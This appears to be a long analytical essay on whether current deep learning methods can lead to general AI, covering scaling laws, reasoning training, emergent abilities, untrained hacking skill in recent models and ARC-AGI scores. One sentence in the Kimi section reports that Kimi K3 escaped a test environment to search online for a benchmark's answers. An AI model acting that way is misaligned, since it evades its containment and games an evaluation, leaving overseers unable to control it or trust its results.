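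The copying example depends on the network's layout. If a network uses the same weights for every digit, what it learns about copying the first three digits also works for the fourth. Transformers do share weights across positions. Belova and colleagues report that transformers can learn to recombine parts in new ways, but that this depends on the data and even on the size of the random weights they start with. They write that it rarely happens "for free", which makes it unreliable but not impossible.

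A language model can also write a one-line program that returns its input, and run it on any number. The software that runs the program handles the variable correctly. Marcus could fairly say that such a system is neurosymbolic and that he was right about the remedy. But then today's methods already include the remedy, at least for tasks that someone can express as a program.

### Systems that build themselves

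In MIRI's 2014 interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, the Icelandic researcher classed all existing approaches to AI, including those based on neural networks, as "constructionist", meaning that people build the system piece by piece. He thought only "constructivist" AI, in which people supply just a seed and the system grows by reprogramming itself, had a chance of becoming general.

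He had two main reasons. The first was that attention, learning and reasoning affect nearly everything a mind does, so a system that lacks one of them may behave quite differently from the complete one. Engineers who add the parts one at a time therefore learn little about how they will work together. The second was that a general system would have to handle new tasks after leaving the laboratory, with no designer there to adapt it.

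The first objection largely doesn't apply to deep learning, because gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, and nobody has to connect separately built modules for attention and reasoning. The second objection still partly applies. Thórisson listed jobs that designers were doing for their systems and others that hardly any system could do, and today's language models now do some of them.

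| Job | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|
| Choosing which tasks are worth learning | Mostly people, through the data, the rewards and their requests |
| Defining the inputs and outputs for each task | Often nobody, because ordinary text is enough |
| Training the system for a new task | Sometimes nobody, if examples in the prompt are enough |
| Dividing a goal into smaller goals | Often the model, in its written reasoning |
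| Judging and improving the system's own way of learning | Mostly people, with help from models that write code |

So deep learning is constructionist in the last row and partly in the first, but much less so in the rows between. Thórisson showed that designers were doing a lot of work that a general system would have to do itself, but he did not show that a system built by designers could never learn to do it.

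Thórisson's own project, AERA, learned to conduct a television-style interview by watching people do it. Its designers gave it a way to inspect its own operation, a programming language that keeps track of time, and some top-level goals. Nobody would put together that starting design by accident. But Thórisson wanted a system that could learn tasks its designers had not anticipated, so anyone who built one should expect some surprises.

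## The view that today's methods, extended, are enough

People who think language models can lead to general AI often quote Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), though Sutton himself doubts that they can. He argued that, in the long run, general methods that can use more computing power beat methods that build in what people know about a subject. Chess programmers spent years trying to capture how grandmasters think, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves on special hardware. General methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers like putting their own understanding into a machine, and doing so usually helps for a while.

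People who expect today's methods to reach general AI see language models as the next example. Sutton only partly agrees, because language models use enormous computing power but learn from human knowledge. He expects his own approach to overtake them. Even if it does, today's methods could reach general AI first.

### From prediction to ability

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the many techniques used in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process. That process is training a network to predict or, equivalently, to compress a very large body of data.

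Prediction and compression are equivalent because a more likely continuation can be stored in fewer bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make the compressed file smaller, and some of them require calculating an answer. Suppose a file of computer code contains a function that counts the working days between two dates, followed by a test that lists two dates and the correct count. A model that has only learned what code usually looks like can predict that a number comes next, but it has to count the working days to give the right number a high probability.

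Supporters expect that the same pressure to predict well will produce whatever else good prediction requires, including the world models that LeCun says are missing. Their view doesn't depend on prediction alone. In Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

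### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
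- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited network, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having limited text.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Other researchers later corrected these values somewhat, but the shape of the curve stayed the same. The team's largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. Doubling the weights multiplies the middle term by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79. That term falls to 0.0660 and the total to 1.919, an improvement of less than 1%.

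| Weights, with 1.4 trillion tokens of text | Predicted loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.937 | |
| 140 billion | 1.919 | 0.018 |
| 280 billion | 1.905 | 0.014 |
| 560 billion | 1.894 | 0.011 |
| Infinitely many | 1.853 | |

Each doubling of the weights adds twice as many as the one before and reduces the loss by about a fifth less. More text also reduces the loss, but halving the part above E takes about 7.7 times as many weights and 11.9 times as much text. Because the computing needed grows with the product of the two, each halving multiplies it by about 90.

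The curve is smooth enough that a team can fit it to small models and, as the online chapter *Scaling Laws* puts it, bet a year of computing on the result. But on its own, the curve predicts shrinking gains. If a developer's computing grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading language models, the removable part of the loss shrinks by about 22% a year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. By early 2025, many people thought this had begun to show. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall".

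### Rewarding answers and reasoning for longer

By then developers had found another way to improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. The training worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Since reasoning models arrived, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. At the older pace, a 22-point gain would have taken nearly four years, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o.

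GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 153. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that their pretraining losses barely differ, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining.

The gains may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI also looked for a speed-up in four separate measures of progress and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like this.

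Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports tests of one family of reasoning models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. Larger models could handle larger problems, but the improvement was less than proportional to model size, and they needed just as many tokens as smaller models. All the models were small by current standards, so the exact rates probably don't apply to today's larger ones.

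The more serious worry is work that no computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked some of them to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Supporters can reply, correctly, that developers have so far put most of their effort into tasks that are easy to reward. But much of people's work can't be checked against a known answer, and nobody has yet shown that rewards for judgment will work as well as rewards for correct proofs.

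### The jump in 2026

Pretraining started improving quickly again in 2026. In November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (the loss in the formula above) of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The first column of this table comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

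| Loss | Model | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| about 0.76 | The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five to six months.

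This need not contradict the scaling law, which predicts a slowdown only if computing power grows steadily. A LessWrong commenter argues in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, using computing power it already had. By a rough calculation from Hoffmann's exponents, a developer that skipped two years of fivefold annual growth in computing power and made it all up in one run would reduce the removable loss by 39%. Those exponents come from ordinary text and may not fit code.

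Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR finds a less obvious break in the curve Anthropic published in December. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat.

### What the loss leaves out

The sevenfold figure does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast, because loss does not fully determine ability. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which is how GPT-4o and o3 could have the same loss and very different scores. Conversely, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in 2026 to match the break in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use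 extra output, and that this can drive benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes.

The better evidence for the view that today's methods are enough is that measured ability kept rising quickly, both while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and after it began to fall sharply. Developers had another source of improvement when one slowed.

Predicting OpenAI's code is also a narrow test. Raschka mentions that developers are still working out how much code to include in training, and adding more could improve this score without improving much else. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, equally good predictions would give about 10% more loss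 per token, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would hide real progress during the flat years.

However, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, on different data. Open-weight models provide a further check. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how their abilities relate to their losses, and got similar results whether he measured the losses on code, web text or a mixture.

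Nobody knows how much further OpenAI's loss can fall. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor, the E in the scaling law, among the four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. If the floor is 0.7 for this code, pretraining can hardly lower the loss any further, but if it is 0.3, most of the improvement may still be to come. Even a high floor would not limit what later training can add. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

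### Data, power and money

The supply of text is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Hoffmann's results imply roughly 20 tokens for each weight, so a model trained once on the whole supply would have 15 trillion weights and need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 27 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that amount in about two years.

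Developers can stretch the supply of training text by training on the same text several times or by having models write new material. Reinforcement learning also needs less human text. These remedies work best in fields where a computer can discard the mistakes. For example, a computer can check the proofs a model writes and keep the correct ones for training, but it has no comparable way to check essays on foreign policy.

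Electricity is a nearer limit on the size of a single run. The 100,000 or more processors that trained GPT-6 Astra would have drawn about 200 megawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. A run a hundred times larger, on the same kind of chip and over the same period, would need 20 gigawatts, more than New York State uses on average. More efficient chips and longer runs would reduce the power needed. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits. Such a run would use 200 times as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training and, by Hoffmann's exponents, would remove a little over half of the removable loss.

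Money may run out first. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to about $2.4 trillion. Companies will spend that much only if investors keep expecting large profits. OpenAI is still losing money, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

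Supporters reply that each level of performance soon becomes much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

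Buyers have not seen savings on that scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both findings can be true, since last year's performance can become very cheap while buyers move to models that use far more tokens for each task. Falling costs make it more likely that developers can afford to keep experimenting, but they do not show that the experiments will produce general AI.

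### New ideas or more scale?

If most of the recent progress came from new ideas, a critic could say that the methods of 2022 were inadequate. Ivanov's analysis roughly estimates how much of the progress came from outside pretraining. Among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Closed models from the largest companies may differ.

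That does not mean half the progress came from ideas. Some of the progress outside pretraining came from using more computing for reinforcement learning and longer answers, and pretraining itself has improved through better techniques as well as larger budgets. Some ideas also help little without scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Nobody could say how much of the larger gain came from the idea and how much from the computing.

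The timing of the speed-ups suggests that at least one idea mattered a great deal. A LessWrong writer argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning caused both speed-ups. If so, the faster pace came from a single change that the two companies adopted at different times.

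Events since 2022 give little support to the prediction, made that year, that larger pretraining runs would be enough by themselves. People who expected neural networks and gradient descent to keep working, with a series of additions, have been much closer to right. All the additions so far belong to today's methods as defined here, but one of them roughly doubled the rate of progress, which seems too large a change to call ordinary improvement. The view that today's methods are enough assumes that developers will find a comparable addition for tasks whose results are slow or difficult to check.

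## How often abilities appear that nobody trained for

Abilities that nobody trained a model to have are better evidence of whether general AI could arise by accident than deliberate improvements, which are weak evidence about accidents. If training often produces such abilities one at a time, it might some day produce enough of them to add up to general AI.

People call almost any new skill "emergent", so this section uses a strict definition. An ability counts as untrained only if the developers used no examples or rewards meant to produce it, nobody predicted that the model would have it, and it is useful for something other than the training task. A model that plays chess because its developers added chess puzzles to the training data does not qualify.

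Calling an ability "untrained" can only mean that nobody chose it as a goal, because a language model has usually seen some examples of whatever it can do. Pretraining data cover most of what people write about, including chess.

### What the early language models picked up

OpenAI's GPT-2 comes close to meeting all three conditions. In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues trained it to predict the text of web pages, after trying to remove all pages that were not in English. It could still translate French into English, though poorly. This surprised the researchers, who checked the data and found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte collection, or one part in 4,000.

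The better-known case is in-context learning, which drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. A user can write three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model will usually supply the French, with no change to its weights. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on arithmetic by putting solved sums in the prompt, followed by a new one. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights got about half of the two-digit additions right and fewer than a tenth of the three-digit ones. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model can't have memorized most of the answers.

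OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but in-context learning improves those predictions. If a page lists countries and their capitals, a model that uses the pattern will predict the next capital better. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described part of the mechanism in 2022. Some of a transformer's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text, learn to find where the current word last occurred and predict the word that followed it. If "Dr Okafor" appears on the first page, the model becomes more likely to predict "Okafor" after "Dr" on the second. In small models these heads form during a short stretch of training, and in-context learning improves sharply at the same time.

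In-context learning was partly expected. The GPT-2 team had speculated that a large enough language model would begin to infer tasks from its input text, and the GPT-3 team built a model more than a hundred times larger partly to test how much this ability would improve with scale. They expected new abilities but could not have listed them in advance.

### Sudden jumps and strict marking

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition doesn't depend on what the developers intended. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such abilities are hard to foresee because performance looks the same at all the smaller scales.

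Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each of which succeeds with chance p. The chance of completing the whole task is p¹⁰, the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed | Logarithm (base 10) of that chance |
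|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | −3.0 |
| 60% | 0.6% | −2.2 |
| 70% | 2.8% | −1.5 |
| 80% | 10.7% | −1.0 |
| 90% | 34.9% | −0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first column rises steadily, but most of the improvement in the second comes in the last two rows. On a test with 100 such tasks, a model at 50% and a model at 60% would probably both score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, scores improved much more smoothly with model size. They could also make the abilities of image-processing networks appear to jump by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

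This is a good reply to anyone who thinks something abrupt happens inside the model. It is less reassuring about surprises, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A model that gets nine of ten steps right may still fail the task. The smooth improvement also helps people anticipate an ability only if they thought to measure the separate steps beforehand.

OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the company forecast the model's average performance on a set of programming problems from training runs that used about a thousandth as much computing. As in the last column of the table, the forecast used the logarithm of the success rate, which changes much more evenly than the rate itself. On some individual problems, larger models still did worse than smaller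 ones. The method also needs the small models to succeed sometimes. If a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, researchers have to run it thousands of times to measure that rate.

Better marking does not remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites work in which some improvements stayed "stubbornly emergent". In such cases the curve that fits the small models does not fit the large ones, so it cannot be used to predict their results. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that models trained with the same amount of computing on different mixtures of text had different abilities. Accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), but later training can make similar models perform differently, as it did with GPT-4o and o3.

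Developers can sometimes predict a model's score on an existing test if they keep the rest of the training much the same. They have no comparable method for abilities that nobody has written a test for, and those abilities matter most for accidents.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. It at first gave the model only to selected partners, because the model was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic's own paper, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), says: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The paper attributes the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

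An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner would not allow. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at writing exploits. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

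The scoring here is all-or-nothing, so some of the jump may be the kind Schaeffer and colleagues described. If there were 400 attempts and an exploit took ten equally difficult steps, going from 2 successes to 181 would mean the chance of getting each step right rose from about 59% to about 92%. That looks less dramatic but is still a large improvement between two models released within months of each other.

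Forecasters could have predicted part of Mythos Preview's improvement at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Extending that trend would have put such a model around November, not in April. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

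Mythos Preview's lead is clearest in writing exploits. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies also began spending far more on looking for them. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation may also not have been entirely untrained. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the hacking abilities of earlier Claude models as by-products of making a useful assistant. But it also says that a small team deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws, while avoiding advanced exploitation and malware. If Mythos Preview had similar training, its skill at exploitation could partly have come from that. The two skills are closely related, since people often confirm that a flaw is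 real by writing code that triggers it.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a clearer example. Anthropic said in its announcement, which the programmer Willison quotes, that it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on hacking tasks. The model still improved substantially at them and came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws.

However, Opus 5 remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This gap is hard to explain by general ability alone, because Anthropic rates the two models as comparable at AI research, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives Opus 5 the best results yet on tests of coding and office work. Something more specific must also matter, perhaps the model's size, its data, or an effort to hold the skill down. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing hacking ability while training an earlier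 model, Opus 4.7.

### Taking the hacking material out

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. Moonshot therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, and published a comparison to a version trained on that material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports both versions' scores on the company's own test, along with the score of the previous model, Kimi K3.

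In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses, with the usual protections switched on. The last column below is a rough calculation of the chance of success on a single attempt. It assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that attempts are independent and that K3 also had three attempts.

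| Model | Tasks solved | Implied chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material left in | 90.5% | 54% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 in tasks solved, or a little over a quarter measured per attempt. Most of the improvement survived, apparently because a model that gets much better at reading, running and debugging code also learns most of what an exploit requires.

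We cannot credit the whole rise from 33.3% to 81% to untrained ability. Moonshot made its cuts in two later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes a much larger programme of reinforcement learning than K3 had, covering hundreds of fields at once. The comparison with K3 therefore reflects many changes, and only the gap between 81% and 90.5% isolates the effect of the cuts.

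Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That overstates the case for the 90.5% version, because Moonshot traced its skill partly to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The released version was trained without those tasks, so it is better evidence of an untrained ability. But Moonshot had watched the skill rise steadily as it increased the training. The ability was therefore largely untrained, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because Moonshot expected it by the time of release.

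A model may also use such a skill without being asked. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

### Has a narrow product turned out to be general?

Nobody can say how often untrained abilities appear, because there is no agreed way to count them. Hacking could count as one ability or several hundred. Developers also find mainly the abilities they test for, and they have more reason to publicize a model that can break into browsers than one that can solve crosswords. Still, the cases suggest that general training regularly produces particular skills that nobody asked for.

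But all of these skills appeared in projects that were seeking broad ability. Anthropic wanted a model that could program, reason and work for hours without help. Hacking consists largely of those things, so the model's hacking skill was an unintended application of a generality that the company was trying to build. General AI would arise by accident only if the generality itself were unintended, so the more relevant question is what has happened to systems whose makers wanted something narrow.

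Some networks have learned more than their makers intended. In 2017 Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units came to track whether a review was favourable, although they had never labelled any reviews. This would help the network predict text, because a complaint is more likely than praise after "the strap broke in two days". The researchers had not expected such a unit, and it worked well enough to rival systems built to detect sentiment. This meets the strict definition better than the hacking cases do, but the result was narrow, and the network did worse on text that was less like a review.

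GPT-2, from the same laboratory two years later, had almost the same training task, but it learned bits of translation, summarizing and question answering. The most obvious difference is that its developers had replaced product reviews with millions of varied web pages. GPT-2 was also larger and used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, it supports the idea that a search finds general abilities when the tasks are varied. It also weakens the argument that language models became general by accident because "predict the next word" sounds like a narrow task, since the researchers chose the data for its breadth.

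Systems trained on one kind of task have stayed narrow, even when they became superhuman at it. AlphaZero taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go better than any person, with a separately trained network for each game, but it gained no other abilities. The transformer's inventors introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate. The design also suited many other tasks, but the translation systems they trained did not start writing programs. That took other people deliberately training transformers on broader data.

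The products on hairyfigment's 2015 list have a similar history. Voice assistants and programming tools are far more general than they were, mainly because companies rebuilt them around large language models. No product on the list is known to have become general through training for its original job.

This is fairly good evidence against general AI arising by accident in a system trained on one narrow kind of data. It is weaker evidence about products that benefit from broad abilities, such as advertising systems, because hardly anyone has trained one from scratch on a leading laboratory's budget. Companies may not need to, since they can now rent a model that someone else made general on purpose if they want their advertising software to understand the world.

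## Whether today's systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

If language models could only recombine what they have seen, they would fail at unfamiliar tasks, and the claim that today's methods are unsuited to producing general AI would be well supported. Some researchers think recombining is all these models can do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe them as "stochastic pattern-completion systems" that move from word to word along paths learned from text. They think making the models larger only extends the coverage of these paths and fills in more of the gaps.

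Language models choose each token from a list of probabilities, but this doesn't explain how they calculate those probabilities. A prompt longer than a few sentences almost certainly did not appear in the model's training data, so the model has to work out what comes next. The dispute is about how much a prompt can differ from the training data before the model can no longer do this.

Problems can be unfamiliar to different degrees. A sum with new numbers only requires applying a known rule. A puzzle might need a rule the solver has never used, built from familiar ideas such as counting and symmetry. A proof might need two methods that nobody has ever combined. Inventing a concept, such as negative numbers or natural selection, goes even further beyond existing work.

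### The ARC puzzles

Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Suppose three example grids each contain several hollow boxes, and in each answer the inside of one box has turned red. In the first two examples, the red box is both the largest and the furthest left. In the third, the largest box is on the right and is still the red one, so the rule must be about size. The solver then has to colour exactly the right squares in a grid with five boxes. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, no two puzzles follow the same design, and they need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist.

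ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, and later levels combine the game's mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 that the organizers keep for their own tests and 55 for a competition.

### How the scores rose

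Scores on the first version rose slowly and then very fast. The best models scored 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, at about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12 a puzzle, largely because it tried far fewer answers in parallel. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

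Small systems improved too. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% with a system that runs offline (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

These two versions test a fairly modest kind of novelty. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that was trained from scratch for an hour and a half and solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version. Vakde points out that every concept those puzzles need also appears in the practice set. The 2025 competition winners prepared with hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. A high score therefore shows that a system can find new rules that combine practised concepts, which takes more than recall, but it doesn't show that the system can handle every kind of new problem.

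ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, but its scores depend on how few actions an AI takes as well as on which levels it completes. On each level, the scoring formula divides a person's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An AI that completes only the first level, with four times as many actions as a person, scores 1/21 × 1/16, or 0.3%, which is about what the best models scored at launch.

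The launch figure in the table below comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the others come from ARC Prize and Faisal. With the standard software, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
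|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but these scores came from different tests, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still about an eightfold rise in two months. Easier marking may explain some of the rise since March, because ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a more forgiving human baseline than the original, which was the second-best of ten first-time players.

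The adapter matters less for the question of novelty. It lets the model access its own earlier thinking, as a human player can, but gives it no hints about the game.

### What Astra did in the games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had made up for the game, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way around a maze with guards and moving patrols, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is very close to what LeCun means by a world model, and Astra built it for a game it had not seen before.

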